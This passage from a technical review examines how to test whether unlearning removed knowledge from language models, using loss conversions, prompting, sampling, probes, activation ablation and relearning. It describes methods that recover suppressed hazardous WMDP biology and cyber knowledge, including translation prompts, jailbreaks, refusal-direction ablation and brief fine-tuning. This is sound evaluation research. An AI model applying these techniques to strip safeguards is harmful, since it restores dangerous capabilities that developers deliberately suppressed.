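|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 33% | 18% |
| 5% | 80% | 62% | 39% |
| 10% | 96% | 85% | 61% |

The answer depends heavily on the exponent, so a tester has to fit the curve to the text in question. With the same illustrative exponent of 0.05, the virology result, a rise of 0.182 nat from 2.596, or 7%, would be a penalty of 74%, compared with 20% for the rise on web text. A rise that looks small in nats could therefore represent most of what a model gained from training on a subject.

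For the Wikipedia models, the fitted curves gave these penalties:

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean the filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general topics, because they had trained on more of that material. SGTM kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter, but lost a little efficiency on everything else, which the paper puts at 5% in one place and 6% in another.

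In the biology column, penalties of 95% and 99% mean that the ordinary recipe would need 5% and 1% of the compute, a fivefold difference. That difference is less certain than the other figures because SGTM's 99% relies on extending the curve beyond the range of the four fitted models. Compute in these runs grows with the square of model size, so the smallest of those models used about 1.8% as much as the largest, and the filters' penalties fall inside that range.

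### What complete ignorance looks like in larger models

Two studies from 2026 apply similar conversions to larger models, and they show that the rise in loss from never having seen a subject can vary widely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to keep out medical knowledge. One version dropped whole medical documents, and another kept the documents but replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder. With document filtering, the largest model's medical loss was one that ordinary training would reach with about 1/30 of the compute. With token replacement, the fraction was less than 1/7,000. The second figure is probably also an extrapolation, because the smallest model used roughly 1/870 as much compute as the largest, if all the models followed the same compute-optimal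 recipe.

Roland and colleagues found much smaller effects in a set of synthetic children's stories sorted by topic. They report a compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the filtered model's loss. For topics that the filter had kept out entirely, the ratio was 0.78, a penalty of 22%. A model can predict most of a story about aliens from what it has learned in stories on other topics, so its loss rises only slightly when it has seen no stories about aliens. Filtering produced a 95% penalty for biology on Wikipedia, but a tester who required the same penalty here would conclude that a model with no exposure to the topic had learned it well.

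The same study suggests that the expected rise depends on model size. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small removable module for each restricted subject. Roland and colleagues tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As model size increased, models trained on data that excluded the restricted subjects fell further behind ordinary models on those subjects, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of the filtered models. Their explanation is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while large models learn more that is specific to each subject. They ran the 2-billion and 5-billion sizes only once each, so the trend is less certain at those sizes.

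A fixed threshold in nats, or even in compute, won't carry over from one subject or model size to another, so each subject and model size needs its own retrained model for comparison.

### When the model has already learned the material

These conversions give the amount of training an ordinary model would need to predict the text equally badly. This is a fair estimate of how little a model knows if it never learned the material. But unlearning may raise the loss by disrupting a model's predictions while leaving its knowledge intact, and then the equivalent compute can greatly understate what the model knows.

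Shilov and colleagues tested this by training their models further on an equal mix of biology and other articles and counting the steps until biology loss fell to the ordinary model's level.

| Model | Steps to ordinary biology loss | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Wikipedia's biology articles came to about 137 million tokens. Training on only a tenth as many tokens undid the effect of RMU, while undoing SGTM or the strict filter took two thirds as many. Most of the biology was evidently still in the RMU model's weights, whatever its loss had been before this training.

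SGTM's slower recovery might have reflected its slightly worse general ability. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss was about the same as SGTM's. SGTM now needed about as many steps to recover as the weak filter and stayed ahead of the strict filter for roughly the first 100. But its biology loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the knowledge may have been removed only superficially.

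The larger studies found the same divide, though it was not always as wide. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, RMU started with a much higher medical loss than the filtered models. Yet at 1.8 billion parameters, it needed 13 times fewer tokens than token removal to return to normal, though only 1.5 times fewer than document filtering. Roland and colleagues compared filtering with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its probabilities evenly on the forget set. On the children's stories, the two looked fairly similar at first, with compute ratios of 0.84 for MaxEnt and 0.78 for filtering. After 75 steps of further training, the ratios were 0.98 and 0.87. MaxEnt had lost nearly all of its effect, which could not have been predicted from the initial ratios.

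A small rise in loss or perplexity can reflect a great deal of missing knowledge in a model that was kept from learning it. The same rise after unlearning doesn't support that conclusion without a further test, because the knowledge may still be recoverable.

### Why researchers still use loss

Researchers rely on loss despite these problems partly because small models can't answer benchmark questions. Rathi and Radford tried question benchmarks on their smaller models and found that even the ordinary versions were too weak to show whether filtering had worked. Shilov and colleagues had the same difficulty with WMDP at 254 million parameters. A model may score 25% on four-choice questions, the same as guessing, both before and after an intervention, even if its loss on the same subject has changed considerably.

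Loss is also continuous, so it changes with small shifts in the probability of any token in the text, whereas a multiple-choice score changes only when a different option ranks first. Measuring loss takes one pass through a text, with no need to generate answers or have a judge grade them. This makes it practical to follow a model throughout training, or to train dozens of comparison models and fit curves to their losses, as all the conversions above require.

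Roland and colleagues say that loss is a strong predictor of performance on other tasks, but concede that it may not give a complete picture. They cite studies of scaling in normal training. The relationship is less certain when someone has deliberately altered a model to raise its loss on one subject. Shilov and colleagues call loss a proxy that may not reflect performance on real tasks or conclusively show that a dangerous capability is gone.

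Rathi and Radford checked the loss against direct tests of medical ability in their largest models. After they trained these models to answer questions, both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams down to around chance, consistent with the loss. In open-ended answers to common health questions, token removal cut correctness at least tenfold, but document filtering had a much milder effect. A document-filtered model with a thirtyfold compute penalty could therefore fail a medical exam and still give some correct medical answers.

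## Can the knowledge still be prompted out or read from the model's activations?

To check whether unlearning has only hidden some knowledge, a tester can reword a question, ask it many times, or examine the model's activations. None of these changes the weights, so any knowledge that turns up must already have been in the model, unless the test itself supplied it.

### The model that forgot Harry Potter

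The best-known early test case is *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model forget J.K. Rowling's novels. They trained the model to continue each passage as if it had never read the books, instead of simply pushing the loss up. "Harry Potter studies", for example, might then lead to an ordinary school subject instead of magic. To create the training targets, they replaced about 1,500 names and expressions with generic ones ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy") and recorded the model's own predictions on the altered text. They also lowered the scores of tokens that became more likely when they trained a copy of the model further on the books. The final training took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the original model.

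They measured forgetting in two ways. For the first, familiarity, GPT-4 graded the model's completions of 300 prompts. A detail unique to the books earned full credit, and a typical theme such as wizards earned a fifth of that. Familiarity fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The second measure is closer to loss. For each of 30 prompts, they added up the probabilities of all next tokens that would reveal knowledge of the books. The average total fell from 0.244 to 0.006. If the probability of a single token fell that much, its loss would rise by 3.7 nats, which is a large increase. Scores on common benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 percentage points.

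Eldan and Russinovich concluded that they had effectively erased the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content, but they found a few leaks, such as a list of fictional schools that still included Hogwarts. They warned that their tests might miss knowledge that a more adversarial questioner could extract, and they released the model so that others could try.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) did so in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. In their tests, the unlearned model's familiarity was 77% below the original's, a large drop, though smaller than the 98% in the first paper. Familiarity stayed below the original's when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Two jailbreak prompts raised it modestly, and it also rose when the prompt included the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the series.

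Lynch and colleagues got a different result when they asked trivia questions. On 1,239 questions with two possible answers, the unlearned model did nearly as well as the original, and on the short-answer version it did better. They think the unlearning steered the model away from Harry Potter vocabulary, which the familiarity score rewards. The model doesn't need that vocabulary to answer a two-option question with "A" or "B".

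Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model more about the books, so the higher short-answer score probably reflects noise or how GPT-4 graded the answers. The comparison would also be stronger if it included a model never trained on the books, because some wrong options were easy to rule out, so two models can look equally knowledgeable by guessing well.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily drew Harry Potter facts from a model after unlearning. This need not contradict the translation result, because a model can identify Harry Potter in Russian and still have a low average familiarity. The paper's examples are a few direct questions, such as who Harry Potter is, and the answers gave little more than that he is a character in Rowling's novels. Lynch and colleagues averaged over many completions, and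 even the original model did poorly in the other languages.

### Why solved examples can bring an answer back

To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model has to give an answer in the required form, and the answer has to be right. Its loss on the correct answer is the sum of two terms:

loss = −ln P(gives one of the options) − ln P(right option, given that it gives one)

Suppose the correct answer is C, and an unlearned model assigns a probability of 0.04 to C and 0.01 each to A, B and D. The remaining 0.93 goes to nonsense or refusals. The loss on C is 3.22 nats, of which 2.66 come from the low combined probability of the four options (0.07). C is still four times as likely as each of the other options.

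Few-shot prompting places several solved examples before the question, which show the model that a letter should come next. If they raise the total probability of the four letters from 0.07 to 0.98 without changing their relative probabilities, the probability of C becomes 0.56 and the loss falls to 0.58 nats. The model now answers correctly, although the prompt gave it no information about the subject. If unlearning had instead left the four options equally likely, the same examples would have raised accuracy only to 25%, the level of guessing.

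The examples may also help because earlier text affects the activations at every later position. A question that follows five solved problems may therefore not put the network into the state in which it learned to withhold the answer. Either way, the examples should come from an unrelated subject so that they can't supply the missing knowledge.

### From 3% to 37%

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, ran this kind of test on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They compared RMU with LLMU, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text. The forget set was either the WMDP material or Wikipedia's biology articles. They then tried five-shot prompts with questions from various school and university subjects, and several kinds of rewording, including translation and plainer vocabulary.

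The reported accuracy gains are more than tenfold. The table below gives the absolute figures for six of the twelve combinations. "Share answered" is the overall accuracy divided by the accuracy on the questions the model answered.

| Model, method and questions | Most effective prompt | Accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, WMDP cyber | Farsi | 1.0% to 17.8% | 2% to 38% | 51% to 47% |
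| Llama, LLMU, WMDP biology | Hindi | 3.0% to 37.4% | 5% to 77% | 59% to 49% |
| Llama, LLMU, general biology | Five chemistry examples | 11.7% to 39.6% | 20% to 62% | 57% to 64% |
| Zephyr, LLMU, general biology | Five physics examples | 7.4% to 25.9% | 16% to 48% | 47% to 54% |
| Llama, RMU, WMDP biology | Five arithmetic examples | 10.8% to 21.3% | 36% to 70% | 30% to 30% |
| Zephyr, RMU, WMDP biology | Hindi | 14.6% to 29.3% | 37% to 91% | 39% to 32% |

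Both of the gains above tenfold came from translation. The largest gain from solved examples was 3.5-fold. In one combination that the table omits, LLMU applied to Zephyr and tested on cybersecurity questions, no prompt raised the score above the original 14.3%.

The ratios are large mainly because the starting scores are so low. Doshi and Stickland chose versions of the models that scored under 20%, which is worse than guessing. A model can score that low only if it often gives no valid answer or avoids the right one. Most of the improvement in the table comes from models answering more often. Even before the translation, the LLMU version of Llama was right on 59% of the WMDP biology questions it answered. Those may have been the easier questions, but when it answered three quarters of all the questions, it was still right on 49% of those, so it clearly retained some of the knowledge.

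The evidence against RMU is weaker. In both RMU rows, the model ended up 30% to 32% accurate on the questions it answered, which is not far above guessing. Doshi and Stickland report a statistical test showing that the answers were not random, but they took the best result from many prompts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The prompts made RMU models answer more often, but the results don't show that much of the hazardous knowledge survived.

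The LLMU version of Zephyr that had unlearned general biology shows particularly clearly that a prompt can still draw out a good deal of knowledge after an enormous rise in perplexity. Its perplexity on ordinary web text was 7.9 before unlearning and 2.1 billion after, far higher than if it had given every token in its vocabulary equal probability. When the prompt began with five physics questions, the model still answered nearly half of the biology questions and got more than half of those right.

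Multiple-choice questions make recovery easier to score, but a user would want more from the model than a selected option. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that testers should also use open-ended questions, because multiple choice misses some failures, including damage to knowledge the model should have kept.

### Prompts written by another model

A tester can also have a second language model write the questions and revise any that fail. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested four unlearning methods this way, including NPO and RMU, on a three-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU's smallest forget set. Several of the unlearned models had a close to perfect forget quality, above 0.91 when given as a p-value instead of its logarithm.

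A judge model scored each response for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. Success rates for the four methods ranged from 72.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

Those figures probably overstate how much knowledge survived. The threshold for success is low, and the second model could keep trying after a failure, with the risk that an optimised prompt supplies part of the answer. The judge's scores also correlated at 0.924 with a measure of word overlap. Since most words in a TOFU answer may only repeat the question, a response can overlap with it heavily and still get the fact wrong. When Gupta and colleagues checked ten responses by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Testing a model that was never trained on the TOFU authors, with the same prompts and judge, would show how much of the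 72.8% is guesswork.

Plain translations into seven languages recovered only 2.95%, in sharp contrast to Doshi and Stickland's results with Hindi and Farsi. One likely reason is that the invented authors existed only in English question-answer pairs, whereas models can learn biology from text in many languages. Doshi and Stickland's models also only had to pick the letter of an answer.

### Ask once, or ask sixteen times

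Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which gives only one answer per question. Deployed chatbots usually sample their answers, so a user who repeats a question may eventually get an answer that never appears under greedy decoding.

The gap can be wide even when the rise in loss is modest. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and unlearning cuts the probability of the whole answer from 0.9 to 0.05. Its total loss rises by 2.9 nats, or 0.14 nat per token, within the range of a modest rise. The model will now usually say something else. But if each draw is independent, the chance of seeing the answer at least once in k draws is

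1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

which is 56% for sixteen draws.

*Leak@k* (2025) gives an example of such a leak, in which the model becomes much more confident about the rest of a sensitive answer once sampling happens to pick its first token. Suppression that works mainly at the first token therefore fails whenever that token is sampled anyway. *Leak@k* also criticises earlier work that drew several answers and averaged their leakage, because the average doesn't show how the risk grows with each attempt.

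Repeated sampling recovered some answers in a test of LUNAR, a recent unlearning method. LUNAR retrains a single matrix in the network so that questions about the forget set lead to activations that normally produce "I don't know". The test used Llama-2-7B and a set of invented legal contracts. The model gave the forgotten answer in about 5% of single sampled responses, but for about 30% of the questions the answer appeared at least once in sixteen responses.

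If the chance had been 5% for every question, the second figure would have been about 56%. The actual figure was lower, which implies that the leakage was concentrated in some questions, while others had a much smaller chance of leaking or none. An average loss over the whole forget set would not separate the two groups.

More draws also give a model more chances to guess correctly. If a contract has ten plausible durations, a model with no knowledge of the contract that guesses evenly among them has about an 81% chance of naming the right one at least once in sixteen draws. The fair comparison is with a retrained model given the same number of draws. This test was informal, covered only one model, and used invented contracts, whose details may be easier to recover than knowledge spread across a model's training data.

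### Training a reader on the activations

A model may carry an answer in its activations and never put it into words. Researchers look for such information with probes, usually in four steps:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers, with its weights frozen, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train a small classifier to predict the right answer from those activations.
3. Test the classifier on questions that it has not seen.
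4. Repeat the procedure on a control, such as the base model, a retrained model or the same activations with shuffled answers.

For a question with two options, the usual probe is linear. If h is the list of activations, the probe learns a weight for each of them (w) and a constant b, and predicts

P(first option is right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Step 3 needs unseen questions because a linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any set of answers, including random ones. A high score on the probe's training questions is therefore not evidence that the activations contain the knowledge. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations at each position in a layer, more than three times the number of trivia questions that Lynch and colleagues had.

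Step 4 is needed because a probe can do well even if the model retains no memory of the forgotten material. *FG-OrIU* (2026), for example, froze unlearned classifiers and trained a new output layer on data that included the forgotten classes. Performance on those classes returned to between 15% and 70% of its original level, which the paper calls superficial forgetting. But features learned from cats and horses also help to recognise dogs, so a new output layer would have some success even when added to a model that had never been trained on dogs. Only performance above that model's level is evidence of memory.

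Lynch and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of the Harry Potter model and, as a control, on each layer of the original. The two sets of probes were equally accurate on questions with easy wrong options, but the unlearned model's probes were slightly worse when the wrong options were more plausible. They also tried an unsupervised method, which looks for a pattern that stays consistent between contrasting answers and uses the known answers only to decide which side means "right". It worked on the easy questions, though less steadily across the layers of the unlearned model, and gave no clear result on the hard ones.

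On the easy questions, probes could evidently read about as much information from the unlearned model as from the original. Even in the original Llama-2, the supervised probes were more accurate than the model's own answers, so some of the information they read had no effect on what the model said. A successful probe is therefore evidence against a claim that the knowledge was removed, but it doesn't show that a user could get the answer from the model.

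A failed probe is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues' probes failed on their RMU model, but later experiments recovered many WMDP answers from RMU models by changing the activations directly.

### Subtracting one direction

Those experiments ablate a direction, which is a fixed pattern across a layer's activations. Ablating it means subtracting the part of the activations that follows that pattern while the model runs. If the model then answers correctly, the knowledge was still present and connected to the model's output, a connection that a probe can't establish.

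According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Łucki and colleagues found in 2024 that removing directions in this way, without changing the weights, brought WMDP biology accuracy back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They concluded that unlearning was no more robust than ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse.

Tests in 2026 on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B gave more mixed results. The tester first checked whether the models had merely learned to refuse. Only one model, unlearned using RMU with ILU (an addition meant to make unlearning withstand later training), could be tested cleanly. The others either had no single direction that controlled refusal or were too badly damaged. Ablating the one model's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%. Its WMDP accuracy did not improve, and the confidence interval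 ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points, so refusal was not what held back its biology answers.

The tester then ablated a direction that reflected how unlearning had shifted the activations on forget-set text. The base model scored 73.2%.

| Method | Accuracy before ablation | Best accuracy after | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% |
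| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
| IDK-AP (trained to say "I don't know") | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |
| Gradient difference | no confirmed recovery | | |
| NPO with ILU | no confirmed recovery | | |

Finding this direction requires the base model, but the answers almost certainly did not come from there. The same pattern is subtracted for every question, so it can't encode which of four options is right for each one. Random directions produced no significant recovery, and scores on general knowledge stayed flat.

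The accuracy figures overstate the recovery, however. The tester had the models write out their answers to questions where ablation had changed the choice. For the two RMU models, the written reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% to 47% of cases. In the rest, it contradicted the answer or was unrelated to it. General damage to the models explains part of this, since only 60% to 63% of the answers that had been correct all along came with sound reasoning. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so its 64% is hard to interpret as recovered knowledge.

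The two cases where nothing was recovered are also ambiguous. The gradient-difference and NPO-with-ILU models may have lost the knowledge, or unlearning may have changed their activations in a way that no single direction captures. Both models were also badly damaged, and the gradient-difference model scored about 25% on general knowledge, no better than guessing.

LUNAR, which changes only one matrix, was much easier to undo. A tester who had the weights from before and after unlearning restored every forgotten answer by removing one direction. Without the original weights, the same approach restored 45% of them.

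### How far have the activations moved?

While these tests all check for particular answers, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured how much unlearning changes a model's activations overall, to see whether that predicts the model's ability to recover. They call forgetting reversible if brief relearning brings accuracy on the forget set almost back to its original level, and catastrophic if performance on the retain set collapses as well. The goal of unlearning is forgetting that is neither reversible nor catastrophic.

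Their experiments show why accuracy alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. They trained Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, to give random answers for 100 forget sets in a row. Forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 0.0% with a high learning rate and to 0.1% with a lower one. After relearning, accuracy was 4.3% for the first model and 80.8% for the second.

Xu and colleagues' main summary measure is the mean PCA distance. At each layer, they use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions along which the base model's activations vary most. They project the models' activations onto the plane formed by those directions, measure how far unlearning has moved them, and average the distance over all layers. They also compare the overall structure of the activations, using a similarity score from 0 to 1, and how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight.

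For gradient ascent on 100 successive forget sets, averaged over four random seeds, they found the following:

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133 | 2.1% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |

The distance separates the model that could not recover from the two that could. But accuracy after unlearning ranks the three models in the same order in this table, so the distance adds less than it seems to. The random-answer models are better evidence that accuracy alone is not enough. The model that did not recover was also not a successful case of unlearning, because it had lost nearly everything, and its retain-set accuracy was still only 1.8% after relearning.

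The distance has no fixed threshold either. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used a method that updates only selected weights and found a distance of 11.8, almost the same as for the second model in the table. Relearning raised forget-set accuracy only from 37.8% to 46.9%, but it used retain-set text, whereas the models in the table had relearned from the forget set itself. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is needed because they did not retrain this model on the forget set, the material most likely to bring the knowledge back. They therefore claim that the distance predicts recovery only when the amount and source of the relearning data are fixed.

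Xu and colleagues tried jailbreaks, other adversarial prompts and five solved examples from the forget set on models that had collapsed but could still recover. None of the prompts worked, but relearning did. A prompt can't repair a network that no longer produces coherent output, so a badly damaged model may still contain the knowledge even when prompting fails to recover it.

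## Does a little further training bring the knowledge back, and what does that prove?

Unlike prompts and probes, relearning changes an unlearned model's weights, and it can restore answers that no prompt could elicit. But the result is harder to interpret, because training can also teach a model something for the first time.

A fact that returns after relearning must have come from the unlearned weights, the relearning text or a lucky guess. If the text neither contains nor implies the fact, and the fact is too arbitrary to guess, it must have come from the weights. For example, nobody can work out one stranger's birth year from the birth years of other strangers, so a model that gives the right year after training only on the others must still have stored it after unlearning.

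Some testers retrain the unlearned model on the forget set itself. Even a model that had never seen that material would eventually learn it this way, so the test shows that knowledge remained only if the unlearned model learns it faster. In the Wikipedia experiment, that comparison showed that RMU had left most of the biology knowledge in the weights.

A failed attempt to bring the knowledge back is weaker evidence than a successful one. The knowledge may be gone, or the tester may have chosen the wrong text, the wrong learning rate or too few steps.

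### Training on text that leaves the answer out

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to bring back particular names by training a model on text that never mentions them. They first used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, unlearn ten fictional authors from the TOFU dataset. One of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, is credited with "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, the model gave the second title as "Tensor Law". Hu and colleagues then trained it on question-answer pairs that named only the first book, and it gave "Le Petit Sultan" again. Both books are invented, so the model could hardly have guessed the title.

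They ran a similar experiment with Harry Potter. They first trained a Llama-2 model further on the novels, then applied Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After training on excerpts from the books, with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, it answered "Hermione Granger".

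In both experiments, relearning restored the missing names more than 70% of the time after shallow unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. Gradient ascent keeps raising the loss, so on TOFU the models whose loss had risen least were presumably the easiest to restore. Success rates on TOFU fell once relearning went past 40 steps.

Hu and colleagues also took models that had unlearned WMDP material and trained them on paragraphs of general knowledge, which GPT had written from public articles. They checked that the paragraphs contained no direct answers to the test questions. On one question about influenza, GPT-4 rated the original model's answer 8, the unlearned model's 1 and the relearned model's 8. This is weaker evidence than the book title, because the rating reflects an answer's relevance to the question, and general articles on virology could teach a model to write relevant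 answers.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, needed very little text to bring the knowledge back. They tested versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned WMDP biology through RMU or NPO. For comparison, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard form of safety training, to teach a third version to refuse such questions. The original model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions.

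| Method | Before relearning | After five forget-set samples | After ten retain-set samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

The last column matters most because the retain set excludes the hazardous material by design. RMU's gain there equals about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273, far more than a model could plausibly learn from ten samples of other material. With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three models recovered fully.

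Further training also reversed RMU more easily than it reversed plain refusal training. NPO was the hardest to reverse, but it had done more damage to the model's general ability. The NPO model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, had fallen from 58.1% to 52.1%, while the RMU model's had fallen only to 57.1%.

### Holding some of the facts back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a more systematic test, starting from a definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

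I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

No one can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it:

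1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some of them does not help with the rest.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into an accessible set and a held-out set.
4. Train the unlearned model on the accessible facts.
5. Test it on the held-out facts.

The unlearning suppressed both sets of facts, so training that undoes the suppression for the accessible facts may also undo it for the held-out ones. But this training can't teach the held-out facts, because they never appear in the training text.

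The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Each dataset had five groups of 157 questions, four of them accessible and one held out. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain statements, but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on material the model should keep fell by no more than 5%. They report the result as a recovery rate:

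recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

| Facts | When the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of 20th-century events | Pretraining | at least 88% |
| MMLU questions, held out by subject area | Pretraining | at least 88% |
| WMDP questions, with overlapping ones removed | Pretraining | at least 88% |
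| Birth years of invented people | Later fine-tuning | under 35% for gradient difference and wrong answers, high for RMU |

The original model also gets the retraining, so practice with the question format can't by itself explain a high recovery rate. But the rate includes correct guesses, so it overstates recovery. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 57%, which is about 80% of the original's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. Deeb and Roger also picked the best result across six learning rates and six passes through the data using the held-out questions themselves, which makes the recovered scores slightly too high. Both corrections are far too small to overturn the conclusion that most of the pretrained knowledge survived.

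Retraining brought back most of the event years even after stronger unlearning with RMU, which cut accuracy on the material to be kept to 25%.

Two further experiments show that the test can distinguish knowledge a model has from knowledge it lacks. In the first, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays and trained it on the accessible ones. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out birthdays, not far above guessing, so the accessible facts had taught it almost nothing about the others.

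For the second, they built a model that was certain to retain knowledge after unlearning. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and changed only the second half to make the model unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Retraining on the accessible birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the held-out ones to 83%.

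The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some facts might not recover the rest. The test also works only for knowledge that divides into independent facts, so it can't be used for skills such as programming.

### Facts that a model learned last

Two of the methods probably removed the birthdays, since their recovery rates were under 35% and guessing alone would produce at least 25%. Retraining also exposed birthdays in the model built to hide them, which shows that it can reveal this kind of fact when it is still there.

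Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, in ways that later training can easily reverse. Benchmarks such as TOFU first teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning and then make it forget them. If Deeb and Roger are right, these benchmarks will make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining, which is what a developer worried about bioweapons needs to remove.

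But they had only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, and RMU failed to remove even those. Hu and colleagues recovered book titles that Phi-1.5 could have learned only from fine-tuning on TOFU. So facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove, but a tester can't assume they are gone.

### Two models with the same outputs

Every test so far began with a model whose answers had got worse in a way that depended on the unlearning method. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when unlearning is perfect as far as anyone can tell from the outputs. Its experiment is the most direct test of what a loss figure can prove.

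They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. A second model of the same design saw only the English, so it shows what the first should be like after forgetting Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for each position in the text is

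KL = Σ p(token) × ln [p(token) / q(token)]

Here p is the English-only model's probability for a token, q is the copying model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. Loss and perplexity depend only on these probabilities, so two models with zero divergence on a text have the same loss on it.

The divergence fell to nearly zero. By any measure based on loss, the bilingual model now did as poorly on Korean as a model that had not been trained on it.

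Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster at every rate. They also trained a third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same English-only predictions. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the formerly bilingual model's advantage came from the weights that had once been trained on Korean, not from learning by imitation.

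A parallel experiment controlled for the possibility that the bilingual model had just become a better learner by reading twice as much text. The models had to lose multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, and the comparison model received extra English text in place of multiplication and division problems. Both had the same number of training steps, and the model that had once known how to multiply and divide still relearned this much faster.

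The models are small, and relearning used Korean text and arithmetic problems of the same kind the models had lost, so the experiments measure how quickly the models relearn and don't recover particular facts. But they show that a model can match the retrained model's loss and still hold the knowledge in a form that training quickly brings back. So a rise in loss, however large, can't rule this out by itself.

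### Can the test supply the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that recovery tests can add knowledge to a model, which evaluators then mistake for knowledge the unlearning method failed to remove.

They rewrote TOFU as 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Microsoft had released Phi-1.5 before TOFU existed, so the model could not have known anything about the invented authors. Its accuracy still rose significantly on questions about other people that it had not trained on. The questions must share patterns that help a model pick the right option without knowing the fact. Perhaps the correct options tend to be longer or sound more like something GPT-4 would write about an author.

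This is a serious problem for any relearning result on such questions that lacks a never-trained control. It matters much less for Deeb and Roger's birthdays, because they ran that control and found almost no gain. Event years, MMLU and WMDP have no such control, because nobody has an otherwise identical Llama-3-8B that was never trained on those subjects. Shared patterns may therefore explain part of the recovery there, although the original model received the same retraining and could use the same patterns.

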